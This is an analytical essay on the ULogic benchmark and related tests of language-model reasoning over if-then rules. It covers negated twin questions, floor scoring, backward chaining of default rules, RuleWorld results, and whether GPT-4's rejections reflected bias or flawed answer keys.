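| P | C | If P, then C | If P, then not C |
|---|---|---|---|
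| true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true or false | true | true |

When P is false, "if P then C" and "if P then not C" are both true. They don't contradict each other. Together they imply only that P is false, since a true P would make C both true and false. Likewise, a rule with variables and its version with the conclusion negated are both true if nothing ever satisfies the premise. "If a person is 300 years old, that person can eat any food" and its negated version are both true in this weak sense, because no one is 300 years old.

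The argument works better with a stronger sense of "if", such as logical entailment. A premise can entail both C and not C only if the premise is impossible. The allergy rule's premise is clearly possible, and nearly all the other premises in ULogic should be too. The argument also works if the question is whether C is very likely given the premise, because the probabilities of C and not C add up to 1 and so cannot both be high.

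A rule and its twin, which has the same premise but the negated conclusion, will rarely both be true but can easily both be false. For example, one rule says that if a person owns a vehicle, the person can drive it. Some owners have no licence, so owning a vehicle does not entail that the person can drive it, nor does it entail that they cannot. Anyone who takes "entails" strictly should therefore answer no to both questions. Logicians call such statements contraries, meaning that they cannot both be true but can both be false. The real opposite of "the premise entails the conclusion" is "the premise does not entail the conclusion", which is much weaker than "the premise entails the negation of the conclusion".

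Raganato and colleagues avoided this problem when they reversed their questions. One question was whether, if every triangle is green, it is certain that every green figure is a triangle, and the answer is no. The reversed question was whether there can be a green figure that is not a triangle, and the answer is yes. Because they changed "certain" to "possible" as well as negating the statement, exactly one of the two questions must have the answer yes. If they had only negated the statement, as in ULogic, the reversed question would have been whether it is certain that some green figure is not a triangle, and the answer would again have been no.

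Wang and colleagues included only rules that they considered correct, so by their standard the correct answer is yes for every rule and no for every twin. But many of these rules are defaults, which usually hold but have exceptions. A strict respondent may reject the allergy rule because some allergies are mild, and reject its twin because others are deadly. Those answers are consistent, but they score zero, the same as saying no to everything. This problem is most serious for the two wordings that ask about entailment and least serious for the one that asks what is very likely.

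### What a twin can expose

Dual-sided probing reliably exposes a fixed preference for yes or no, which some models have. For instance, *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared yes-or-no questions with multiple-choice questions about the same facts and found that models gave more negative answers to the yes-or-no questions.

Plausible arguments can also hide a model's preference for one answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) had 15 models reason step by step through pairs of opposite questions. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly said no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" makes little sense for places on different continents,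 and wrongly said no again. Over 200 attempts at each question, it said no 99% of the time to the first and 63% of the time to the second.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 such pairs, collecting ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as a problem only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had problems with 13.5% of the pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed up to 1,024 tokens for reasoning, had problems with two pairs, or 0.04%. The researchers could detect these problems only by comparing answers to the two questions, not by reading a single explanation. They had also removed pairs for which it would be reasonable to give both questions the same answer, a check that ULogic lacks.

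A twin can also expose some kinds of word association. If a model accepts the allergy rule only because "allergic", "contains" and "eat" are all about food, it will probably accept the twin too, since the twin has almost the same words.

But changing the conclusion would not reveal a more specific association. "Allergic" often occurs near "cannot eat" and seldom near "can eat", so a model could accept the rule and reject the twin without tracking which variables the facts share. Detecting this mistake requires a test that changes the premises, such as the broken rule with Substance W.

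A twin also can't always reveal a preference that depends on the word "not". Suppose a model accepts every rule with a positive conclusion and rejects every rule with a negative one. If the original rule says that a person can drive a vehicle, the model accepts it and rejects the twin, so it gets full credit. For the allergy rule, it gets both answers wrong. Its score on the whole test would be the share of original rules with positive conclusions. Wang and colleagues did not negate conclusions about locations and people's needs, so the model could score 100% on those rules without understanding any of them. Results for positive and negative conclusions should therefore be reported separately, as Wang and colleagues did for part of their results.

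### Scoring a model by its weaker answer

Another way to deal with a preference for yes or no is to ask some questions whose correct answer is yes and some whose correct answer is no, then report the lower of the two accuracies. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) did this in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* to test inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, if Savir is probably going to be at the party, it follows that he might be there, but the reverse does not follow.

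Their benchmark has 14,320 questions based on ten valid and three invalid patterns of inference. Some questions are affirmative ("Is it true that ...?") and others are negated ("Is it false that ...?"), which reverses the answer that counts as correct. This gives four groups of questions, and the score is:

```
accuracy on yes-items = average of (valid, affirmative) and (invalid, negated)
accuracy on no-items  = average of (valid, negated) and (invalid, affirmative)
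floor                 = the lower of the two
```

A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that guesses at random has a floor of about 50%. The small model Qwen3-0.6B was right on 94% of the yes-items but only 9.5% of the no-items. Its overall accuracy of 55% might be mistaken for weak reasoning, but its floor of 9.5%, on the no-items, shows that it said yes to nearly everything.

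Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 50%. Gemma 4 31B had the highest at 67.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 64.2%, while Claude Opus 4.7 had 57.0%. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could and scored only the first word of each answer, so these are scores for immediate answers.

The strongest models score low partly because the benchmark marks some questions incorrectly. One question supposes that Savir might be at the party and asks whether it is false that he will probably be there. The benchmark counts "yes" as correct, but the premise leaves the matter open, so the answer should be "no" or "don't know". The justification for ULogic's scoring contains the same mistake of treating a conclusion that does not follow as false. The benchmark's answer is right for other wordings, because it is invalid to conclude from "might" that he probably will.

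Opus 4.7 was right on 87% of the affirmative questions about invalid inferences but only 25% of the negated ones. Counting only affirmative questions raises its floor from 57% to 87% and that of Gemma 4 31B from 67.5% to 98%, while Sonnet 4.6 hardly changes, at 65%. Only ten models are then above 50%, up from nine, so most still fail. But the claim that even the best models barely beat chance depends on including the negated questions.

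Negated questions can also be ambiguous. A yes to "Does it not follow that ...?" may mean that it does follow or that it does not. Averaged over all models, accuracy was 29% on this wording, compared with 49% to 58% on the other four negated wordings. Both Claude models and Gemma 4 31B did at least 60 points worse on it. ULogic avoids this ambiguity by negating the rule's conclusion instead of the question.

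The floor is easier to calculate than a dual-sided score because it doesn't require matched pairs, but it is less informative. If a model is right on 90% of the yes-items and 90% of the no-items, its floor is 90% whether or not its mistakes involve the same inferences. For matched pairs, the floor is the highest possible dual-sided score.

### Both right, both wrong or one right

Jiang and Zhai kept the pairs and also recorded how a model fails. In their method, competence-based evaluation, the two questions in a pair have the same correct answer but different wording. Their main task describes a line of people in randomly ordered statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob". The model has to say whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The second version rewords some statements, using the form "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles them again.

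Let R be the share of pairs for which both answers are right, D the share for which both are wrong, and U the share for which exactly one is right. Then

```
R + D + U        = 100%
average accuracy = R + U/2
agreement        = R + D
```

Half of the correct answers are yes, so a model that always says yes will be right on both versions in 50% of the pairs and wrong on both in the other 50%. Random guessing gives 25% both right, 25% both wrong and 50% only one right. A constant answer scores 0 with ULogic's twins but looks perfectly consistent here, so readers need to check D as well as agreement.

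GPT-5-mini was right on 70.0% of the original versions and 72.0% of the reworded ones. These figures look stable, but for individual pairs the results were:

| Result for the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both right | 54.6% |
| Both wrong | 12.6% |
| One right | 32.9% |

The average accuracy is 54.6 + 32.9/2, or about 71%, which matches the two separate scores. But the model changed its answer in almost a third of the pairs, from right to wrong in 278 and from wrong to right in 314, so the changes nearly cancelled out. With accuracies of 70% and 72%, the share of pairs with two right answers could have been anywhere from 42% to 70%. If the two answers had been independent at each length of line, this share would have been about 51%, not far below the actual 54.6%.

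Much of this inconsistency appears even when the wording stays the same, at least for GPT-5-mini at its minimal reasoning setting. When Jiang and Zhai sent the model exactly the same question twice, it gave the same answer only 75.1% of the time. Rewording the question reduced agreement by a further 8 points, to 67.1%. Anyone who compares two wordings should therefore also repeat one of them unchanged.

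A model's preference for answering yes can also depend on the vocabulary. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 93.1% of the original questions about who is in front of whom. When the questions described the same lines of people as running from left to right, its accuracy fell to 70.9%, and it answered yes 78% of the time, although yes was correct only half the time.

Reasoning before the answer made a large difference. The table shows GPT-5.4's results at four levels of reasoning effort, averaged over lines of 4 to 1,024 people and separately for lines of 2,048.

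| Effort | Original, up to 1,024 | Reworded, up to 1,024 | Agreement, up to 1,024 | Original, 2,048 | Reworded, 2,048 | Agreement, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

For lines of up to 1,024 people, the model was almost perfect at medium and high effort. At low effort it did well on average, but agreement fell to 78.0% for the longest of these lines. With 2,048 people, its accuracy on the reworded versions was 65.0% even at high effort.

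At 2,048, agreement was highest with low effort, but in many of the agreeing pairs both answers were wrong. Average accuracy was 58.75% and the answers differed in 17.5% of the pairs, so both were right in 50% and both wrong in 32.5%. With high effort, both were right in 63% and both wrong in only 4%, so ranking the two effort levels by agreement alone would wrongly put low effort first.

Length may be only part of the reason for the failure at 2,048 people, because Jiang and Zhai built the reworded versions differently there. For shorter lines, they reworded one continuous stretch at the far end. For 2,048 people, they reworded each statement with probability one half, and mixing the two forms along the whole line may have caused some of the drop on the reworded versions.

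The task does not necessarily require long chains of reasoning, because the question is always about the two ends of the line and one statement can be enough to answer it. If Amy is at one end and is in front of Bob, she must be at the front. A longer line mainly adds more text to search, so the results show how reliably a model finds and applies a simple rule as the text grows.

Jiang and Zhai also tried their method on if-then rules made of invented words, which are closer to the rules in this field. In one version the rules take the form "If a and b, then c", and in the other they state that c holds whenever a and b hold. The model decides whether a given statement follows from the rules. With four rules, Qwen3.5-27B was right on both versions in 95.5% of the pairs and GPT-4.1 in 90.0%. With 32 rules, these figures fell to 42.5% and 36.0%, below the 50% that a model would get by always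 answering yes. Adding rules made the proofs longer and also added irrelevant material, so we can't tell from this experiment which caused the drop.

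## Chaining short rules into long ones

Nearly half of the rules in ULogic are compositional. Wang and colleagues used these longer rules to test whether a model that can judge a short rule can also judge a long one. They did not have annotators check the long rules, arguing that correct rules always combine into correct rules. If that argument is wrong, models may score lower on long rules because more of those rules are incorrect, rather than because the models reason badly.

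### Backward chaining

To lengthen a rule, Wang and colleagues picked a fact in its premise, found another rule that has this fact as its conclusion, and replaced the fact with that rule's premise. The rule gets longer because the replacement has at least two facts. They had also used this method, called backward chaining, to vary the predicates by swapping one fact for another.

Suppose the linking rule is that if a person reacted badly to a food that contains a substance, the person is allergic to the substance. One step of backward chaining then changes the premise of the allergy rule and leaves its conclusion alone:

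```
Old premise:   AllergicTo(Person X, Substance Z),
               Contains(Food Y, Substance Z).

Linking rule:  AllergicTo(Person X, Substance Z) :-
                   ReactedBadlyTo(Person X, Food A),
                   Contains(Food A, Substance Z).

New premise:   ReactedBadlyTo(Person X, Food A),
               Contains(Food A, Substance Z),
               Contains(Food Y, Substance Z).
```

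The length of a rule is the number of facts in its premise, and its depth is the number of replacement steps. The allergy rule starts with length 2 and depth 0, and the result has length 3 and depth 1. Wang and colleagues took between one and three steps. Two more steps could look like this:

| Step | Fact removed | Facts added | Length | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | X is allergic to Z | X reacted badly to Food A, and A contains Z | 3 | 1 |
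| 2 | Food A contains Z | Food A comes from Facility B, and B uses Z | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | X reacted badly to Food A | X fell ill at Event C, and C served Food A | 5 | 3 |

After the third step, the rule implies that if Ana fell ill at a party that served satay from a factory that uses peanuts, and a cake contains peanuts, then Ana cannot eat the cake. Each step sounds fairly natural, but few people would accept the whole rule.

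Length and depth are related, but rules of the same length can differ in depth. The minimum driving age rule has three facts in its premise at depth 0, while the allergy rule needs one chaining step to reach three. ULogic's rules have up to six facts, and 2,135 rules have depth 1, 1,952 have depth 2 and 2,593 have depth 3.

Building all of these takes 13,818 replacements, counting every step behind every rule. Wang and colleagues had only 2,559 linking rules, so each one occurs in about five compositional rules on average. One bad linking rule can therefore spoil several long rules.

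### Do correct rules always combine into a correct rule?

If two short rules are strict, meaning they have no exceptions, the long rule made by chaining them is strict too. Suppose the original rule is "if P and Q, then R" and the linking rule is "if S, then P". Backward chaining gives "if S and Q, then R". Whenever S and Q are true, S makes P true, and P and Q together make R true.

But the rules in ULogic are mostly defaults. Suppose Ana reacted badly to satay because of the peanuts. Satay also contains salt, so the linking rule implies that she is allergic to salt, and the long rule implies that she cannot eat bread. The linking rule does not allow for the possibility that another ingredient caused the reaction, so if satay has ten ingredients and Ana is allergic to one, the rule is wrong about the other nine.

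By the standards of strict logic, the fault lies in the linking rule itself rather than in combining it with another. But an annotator who thinks of peanuts when reading "Substance Z" might well approve the linking rule, and nobody would then check what it implies about salt and bread.

Chaining rules makes such mistakes more common. If 5% of the primitive rules that passed the human check were wrong, about 19% of depth-3 rules would contain at least one wrong part, because each combines four primitive rules.

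Good default rules can also combine into a bad one. Doctors treat some food allergies by having patients eat small, slowly increasing amounts of the food. The rule that a person having this treatment for a substance is allergic to it has hardly any exceptions, and the rule that a person allergic to a substance cannot eat foods containing it is a good default. Together, they imply that a person having the treatment for peanuts cannot eat any food that contains peanuts, even though the treatment involves eating peanuts. Similarly, penguins are birds and birds normally fly, but penguins do not fly.

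Logicians have studied exactly when such chains are safe. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990), Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor write α |~ γ for "if α, normally γ" and compare two principles:

```
Transitivity:  from  α |~ β  and  β |~ γ        conclude  α |~ γ
Cut:           from  α |~ β  and  α and β |~ γ  conclude  α |~ γ
```

Kraus and colleagues reject transitivity and accept cut. With transitivity, we could infer that penguins normally fly from the rules that penguins are birds and that birds normally fly. Cut doesn't license this inference, because it requires that things that are both penguins and birds normally fly, which is false. Kraus and colleagues prove that, given their other basic principles, accepting transitivity means accepting monotony, so that no further information could defeat a default.

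Their example of cut concerns a racehorse called Fireball. If we expect rain tonight, and Fireball normally wins when it has rained, we can expect Fireball to win.

Backward chaining in ULogic resembles transitivity. The annotators judged whether R follows from P and Q, but not whether it still follows when S is also known. In the treatment example, S defeats the conclusion. Using cut instead would require checking each link given all the other facts in the long rule. That would be about as much work as checking the long rule itself, which Wang and colleagues hoped to avoid.

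Even cut can weaken a conclusion if "normally" means "with a probability above some threshold", as Kraus and colleagues point out. The two probabilities multiply:

```
P(γ | α)  ≥  P(β | α) × P(γ | α and β)
```

If both probabilities on the right are just over 0.9, the formula guarantees only that the conclusion's probability is over 0.81. *Default Logic in a Coherent Setting* avoids this drop by requiring the probabilities to equal 1, but transitivity can fail even then. Wang and colleagues asked people whether a rule was correct with high probability, which is closer to a threshold than to a probability of 1.

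The loss grows with depth. Suppose each short rule holds 90% of the time and the exceptions are independent:

| Depth | Short rules in the chain | How often they all hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 2 | 81% |
| 2 | 3 | 73% |
| 3 | 4 | 66% |

If the exceptions are not independent, the figure for four rules can range from 60%, when exceptions never coincide, to 90%, when they always do. The conclusion may also be true for another reason, so it can hold more often than the chain does. And if one rule defeats another, as in the treatment example, the conclusion may almost never hold.

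If a conclusion holds 66% of the time, neither it nor its opposite is very likely, so a careful respondent could reject both and get no credit under dual-sided scoring.

### Three shapes of premise

Wang and colleagues also sorted rules with two or more facts in the premise into transitive, disjunctive and disjunctive-transitive ones. They describe a transitive rule as typically a straightforward chain from X to Y. In one example they gave GPT-4, a person cannot attend an event if the person has a criminal record for an offence, a law prohibits that offence, the law is in force in a region, and the event takes place in that region. These facts link the person to the event through the offence, the law and the region. The allergy rule is also a chain, and it remains one after all three steps above.

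In logic, "disjunctive" normally means "or". *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert, 2025) uses the word for reasoning about alternatives. But ULogic's disjunctive rules contain no "or", since the comma between facts always means "and". Wang and colleagues illustrate these rules with examples, and the name probably refers to separate branches in the premise. A disjunctive-transitive rule would then have branches that are themselves chains.

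We can make a rule of this kind from two rules about cooking that Wang and colleagues also used as examples for GPT-4. One is that a person can cook a food if the person can use a tool for cooking it. The other is that a person can cook a food if the person has the skill it requires. Joining the two premises with "and" gives two paths from the person to the food:

```
One path:    Person X --- Substance Z --- Food Y

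Two paths:   Person X --- Tool Z ---- Food Y
             Person X --- Skill A --- Food Y
```

The premise means "and", so a person needs both the skill and the tool to satisfy it. This makes the combined rule more reliable than either short rule, since someone who has a pan but doesn't know how to use it is no longer an exception.

Lengthening a premise can therefore make a rule more or less reliable. Adding a condition usually makes it more reliable, but backward chaining usually makes it less reliable because it replaces a condition with indirect evidence for it, such as a bad reaction in place of an allergy.

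### Scores on longer rules

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and people on rules with one to four facts in the premise and depths of 0 to 3. All three models and people scored lower as the rules got longer and deeper. People did better than the models throughout, and their lead was largest on the more complex rules.

All three models did worst on disjunctive-transitive rules, and the two GPT-3.5 models did especially poorly on them. GPT-4 generally did at least as well as the others, but it did much worse than GPT-3.5-Turbo on transitive rules, where it often responded that the premise was incomplete.

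Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to harder reasoning. A long rule requires more steps, and an error at any step can ruin the answer. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it will complete four steps correctly about 66% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to the unreliable rules, so the two explanations predict much the same curve. The test also made multi-step reasoning harder by requiring the models to answer before writing out any reasoning.

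The other explanation is that the longer rules are less often correct. The decline among people fits this well, since people can usually follow a sentence with three or four conditions and may have rejected some long rules for good reasons. But it also fits the idea that long rules are harder to follow, since the participants were paid online workers reading sentences full of letters, and some may have lost track of which food was which.

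The paper's own check of the 1,104 test rules should have removed the worst combinations, so bad rules are a weaker explanation here than they would be for the full collection. They are still a possible explanation, because a rule that is right two times out of three can look acceptable to a person who checks it against one typical case.

The larger gap between models and people on complex rules is the best evidence that reasoning played a part. If only the rules had got worse, people's and models' scores might have fallen by similar amounts. But models may be stricter than people about exceptions, and long chains have more exceptions. In that case, the gap would grow even if the models followed every step.

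Wang and colleagues report length and depth separately, so a score for rules with three facts can mix primitive rules, such as the one about driving, with compositional ones. Reporting the two together would help to show whether scores fall because the reasoning is harder or because the rules are less reliable. Extra facts often make a primitive rule more reliable, so if scores fell as primitive rules got longer, that would suggest harder reasoning. A decline with depth among rules of the same length would suggest less reliable rules.

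Another way is to lengthen only strict rules. In the rule about towns and regions, for example, a researcher can add as many larger regions as needed without introducing an exception, so any decline would have to come from the reader.

### Chains of invented rules

RuleWorld, which Yu and colleagues released in August 2026, comes close to such a test. Its rules are made up and have no exceptions, so a chain does not become less reliable as it grows. The models apply the rules instead of judging them, and they can reason in writing before they answer.

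The benchmark has questions that need one rule, questions that need several rules in parallel, and questions that need a chain of two to four steps. A parallel question might ask how many warm teeth an owl has and how many rough cores a pigeon has, and neither answer depends on the other. In a chain, each step needs the result of the one before. In one example, the question is how many muddy livers a medium duck has after a huge cat believes it:

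```
1. If A believes B, B enters the royal court.      The duck is in the royal court.
2. Anything in the royal court is severely         The duck is severely depressed.
   depressed.
3. Anything severely depressed gets 2 eternal      The duck gets 2 eternal souls.
   souls.
4. A medium duck has 10 muddy livers, and gaining  10 + 2 × 3 = 16 muddy livers.
   1 eternal soul brings 3 more.
```

Yu and colleagues put 1,000 rules into the prompt, only a few of them relevant. The table shows results for rules in English. The last column gives a rough prediction of the chain score, based on using the parallel score as the accuracy on a single step and assuming that errors simply accumulate over two, three or four steps.

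| Model | One rule | Parallel | Chain | Chain, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 86% | 64% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 91% | 47% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 90% | 72% | 38% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 49% | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 76% | 28% | 45% |

Every model did worst on chains. The scoring alone would make chain scores lower than parallel ones, because parallel questions earn partial credit while a chain's single final answer is either right or wrong. GPT-5.5 scored lower on one rule than on several, but this may be due to chance, since each one-rule score comes from only about 50 questions.

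The predictions allow for that difference. They are almost exactly right for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, so accumulating errors could explain those results. Qwen3-32B did better than predicted, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.1 did much worse. The prediction is crude, partly because a parallel answer with the wrong number of items scores zero, but something besides accumulating errors seems to have made chains harder for the two GPT models.

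One likely reason is that the relevant rules are harder to find. A parallel question mentions the owl, its state and its warm teeth, so a model can search the rules for those words. The question about the duck does not mention the royal court, depression or eternal souls, so the model has to work out each step before it can search for the next rule.

Yu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-32B by removing all the irrelevant rules. Average accuracy across all question types was then between 74% and 90%, depending on the model and the notation, compared with between 46% and 67% with 1,000 rules. Finding the relevant rules is therefore a large part of the difficulty in RuleWorld.

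Some of the mistakes are clear failures of chaining. In one case, entering a celestial garden sets off a series of changes that reduces a fox's ashen frosts from 7 to 1. The model found the rule that gives the fox 7 but didn't follow the changes that reduce it to 1.

Other mistakes are debatable. In the question about the duck, one model answered 10 instead of 16. It correctly followed the chain as far as the 2 eternal souls, but did not apply the last rule, on the grounds that the duck "gets" the souls and the rule applies when something "gains" one. Yu and colleagues count this as an error because the words mean the same. They do in ordinary English, but the rules describe a world unlike ours, so it is less obvious that a reader should go by ordinary meaning. The symbolic notation has different predicates for getting and gaining, so in strict logic the last rule would not apply. The prompt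 does not explain whether to treat the two words as equivalent.

It is unclear how many questions have this problem. Long chains are especially likely to have it because they can end with a rule about gaining or losing something. The problem may have lowered the chain scores of models that read the rules literally.

Yu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to look up the relevant rules again at each step. It scored 72% on chains in English with 1,000 rules, more than any of the large models. Without the training and with all the rules in its prompt, it scored about 3%. The look-up method probably helped, but the model also trained on 111,200 questions from RuleWorld and could have learned from them that "get" and "gain" are interchangeable.

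RuleWorld supports the view that chaining is hard in itself, since exceptions to the rules cannot explain its low scores. But we can't use it to estimate how much of the decline in ULogic has the same cause, because RuleWorld's chain questions also require a search through 1,000 rules, which ULogic's questions do not.

### Later tests with ULogic's rules

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of ULogic's test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is RuleBench, in which Sun and colleagues reused about 1,100 of the rules that Wang and colleagues had checked. GPT-4 Turbo turned each rule into a short story about particular people and things, followed by a question. For the allergy rule, the story might be about Ana and a plate of satay.

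When Sun and colleagues gave seven models the question together with the right rule, accuracy ranged from 89% to 99%. GPT-4 Turbo and the much smaller Llama 3 8B both reached 99%. The scores are high partly because the models only had to apply the given rule, and they could often have guessed the conclusion from everyday knowledge. Sun and colleagues do not break the results down by length, depth or structure, and all seven models date from 2024 or earlier.

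ULogic measured the decline with length and depth only in GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5. Newer models would probably have little trouble following a premise with four or five facts, since GPT-5.4 was almost perfect on lines of up to 1,024 people when it could reason at length. It is harder to predict how they would judge a long rule whose links all have exceptions. A rerun would need a separate measure of how often each long rule holds. Otherwise, a model that noticed the exceptions could again score worse than one that missed them.

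## When the model's wrong answer may be right

Wang and colleagues read GPT-4's explanations to find out why it did worse than GPT-3.5-Turbo on transitive rules. GPT-4 often hedged with phrases such as "it does not necessarily mean". The researchers call this a "necessary bias", a tendency to consider everything a conclusion requires and so avoid a definite answer. But GPT-4 would also have hedged if it had detected real gaps in the rules. Deciding between these explanations requires checking whether the test's answer key is right.

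### One required skill

Wang and colleagues publish one of the rules that GPT-4 rejected. In symbolic form, it would look roughly like this:

```
CanCook(Person X, Food Y) :-
    HasJob(Person X, Job A),               % the person's job
    RequiresSkill(Job A, Skill Z),         % a skill the job requires
    RequiredForCooking(Skill Z, Food Y).   % cooking the food requires it too
```

The answer in the key is "true". GPT-4 answered "false" and explained that the person may have the skill, but that cooking also takes knowledge of recipes and techniques.

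A pharmacist's job requires weighing out small amounts accurately, and so does baking macarons. If the rule had no exceptions, every pharmacist could bake macarons. Many can't, so the rule is false as a strict rule, and GPT-4 was right to reject it.

The rule treats a necessary condition, something one cannot do without, as a sufficient condition, something that is enough by itself. If cooking a food requires a skill, anyone who can cook the food has the skill. It does not follow that anyone with the skill can cook the food:

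```
Given in the premise:        CanCook(X, Y)   →  HasSkill(X, Z)
Needed for the conclusion:   HasSkill(X, Z)  →  CanCook(X, Y)
```

Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent.

It is harder to say whether the rule is a good default, because that depends on the skill. Someone whose job requires making sushi can normally make sushi. But the rule covers every skill that a job and a dish share, many of which are as general as weighing things or following written instructions. GPT-4's answer could therefore be wrong only if the rule is read as a default, and even then the key's answer is doubtful.

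The same pattern appears in the examples that Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 when they asked it to write rules. In one, a person who has mastered a skill required for cooking a food can cook it, and in another, a person who has the authorisation required for driving a vehicle can drive it. The rule about the minimum driving age works the same way, but a forty-year-old who has never had a lesson is old enough to drive a bus and can't drive one. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 filter the candidate rules, they also showed it a version of the age rule as an example of an accurate rule. GPT-4 then lost credit in the test for rejecting the kind of rule that they had instructed it to write and approve.

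### Unable or ill-advised?

The allergy rule has a different problem, because "cannot eat" can mean more than one thing. The table shows how each meaning affects the answers to the rule and its twin.

| Meaning of "can eat" | "The person cannot eat the food" | "The person can eat the food" | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is physically able to eat it | No | Yes | 0 |
| Can normally eat it without harm | Yes | No | 1 |
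| Can always eat it without harm (no exceptions) | No | No | 0 |

A respondent who takes "can" to mean physical ability seems to have the allergy rule backwards, but both answers are right in that sense of the word. "Can drive" is similarly ambiguous, since a twelve-year-old who grew up on a farm may know how to drive a tractor but not be legally allowed to drive it on the road. Replacing "cannot eat" with "cannot safely eat" would remove the ambiguity from the allergy rule, but the rule would still have exceptions.

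### Five wordings with different standards

ULogic's five question wordings also set different standards for a correct rule:

| Wording | Standard it suggests | Answer for a good default rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Very likely to be true" | It usually holds | Yes |
| "Valid and correct" | No exceptions if "valid" has its logical meaning, otherwise looser | No or yes |
| "Entails" (two wordings) | No exceptions in logic, "most likely true" in much language research | No or yes |
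| "Can we draw the conclusion?" | It is a reasonable inference | Yes |

A model that takes "valid" and "entails" in their logical sense will accept a good default rule in two of the five wordings and reject its twin in all five, so it gets 40% of the credit for that rule. If half the rules in a test are strict and half are good defaults, the model scores 70% without making a mistake. A person with the same knowledge could score 100%, because Wang and colleagues asked people whether each rule was correct "with high probability". Separate scores for each wording would show how much the wording affects the model's score.

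This doesn't excuse GPT-4's answer about cooking, because the question in that case was whether the rule was "very likely to be true". GPT-4 responded with what it does not "necessarily" mean, which is a stricter standard. But even "very likely" is ambiguous when it applies to a rule with variables:

```
Is it likely that the rule has no exceptions?
    P(for all X, Y, Z:  premise → conclusion)

Is the conclusion likely in a particular case?
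    P(conclusion | premise)
```

For the allergy rule, the first probability is practically zero because some allergies are mild, while the second may be well over 90%. The question was whether "the input rule" was very likely to be true, which literally refers to the first probability, though Wang and colleagues evidently meant the second.

Wording can change models' answers greatly even when the meaning stays much the same. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tried several phrasings of one default inference, such as "can we reasonably infer" and "is it reasonable to conclude". They report correlations for these variants ranging from 0.99 to −0.05.

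### The case for the key

Everyday rules are useful because they allow exceptions. A waiter who hears that Ana is allergic to peanuts should not serve her satay, even though some allergies are mild. A rule base limited to rules without exceptions would lose nearly everything people know about food, tools and illness, and would no longer test common sense. Human judgment also supports the answer key, since three annotators approved every primitive rule and Wang and colleagues checked all the test rules.

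Some evidence suggests that models have trouble with what people leave unsaid. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares people and models on if-sentences. It found no difference on the control questions, but the models did much worse than people when the answer depended on pragmatics, meaning what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. A model that reads the allergy rule too literally may have the same weakness.

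GPT-4 might also have hedged regardless of whether a rule had gaps. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) reports that language models, unlike the people in its experiments, have a significant tendency to answer "no" to questions about what must be the case. It suggests that this tendency may come from the models' architecture or their training, for example reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers shape a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues had tentatively suggested that the same kind of training caused GPT-4's hedging. Neither paper tests this explanation. OpenAI also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on human preferences, and that model had less trouble with the transitive rules, so such training cannot fully explain the hedging. A direct test would give the same rules to one model before and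 after this part of its training.

Testing GPT-4 on transitive rules without exceptions, such as the rule about towns and regions, could separate bias from good judgment. If it still replied that the conclusion does not necessarily follow, it would have a bias. If it accepted these rules but rejected the one about cooking, it would be distinguishing good rules from bad ones. Wang and colleagues did not separate the two kinds of rule, so their results are consistent with either explanation.

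### How people react to a further requirement

GPT-4 rejected the cooking rule because it thought of something else that cooking requires. Psychologists have found a similar reaction in people and call it the suppression effect. Byrne (1989), in *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*, first showed it with arguments like these:

```
Basic argument:        If she has an essay, she will study late
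                       in the library.
                       She does have an essay.
                       So she will study late there.

Further requirement:   She will study late in the library if it
                       stays open.
```

Almost everyone accepted the basic argument. When Byrne added the sentence about the library staying open, only 38% still accepted the conclusion, as Cariani and Rips report in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*. In later experiments that asked people whether the conclusion follows, typically about half accepted it. The extra sentence reminds people that the library might be closed, without implying that it is.

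An extra sentence has no such effect if it gives another reason for the same result. When people read that she will also study late if she has textbooks to read, they accept the conclusion about as often as before. Both extra sentences have the same logical form, so form alone cannot explain the difference. People need to know that a closed library would stop her from studying there and that a lack of textbooks would not.

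People do withdraw a different inference, the fallacy of affirming the consequent, when they learn of another reason for the same result. In this case, the fallacy is to conclude that she has an essay to write because she is studying late. According to *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023), only 13% of Byrne's participants drew this conclusion after reading about another possible reason. The cooking rule contains the same mistake about its required skill, so people might also reject it more often if they were first told what else cooking requires.

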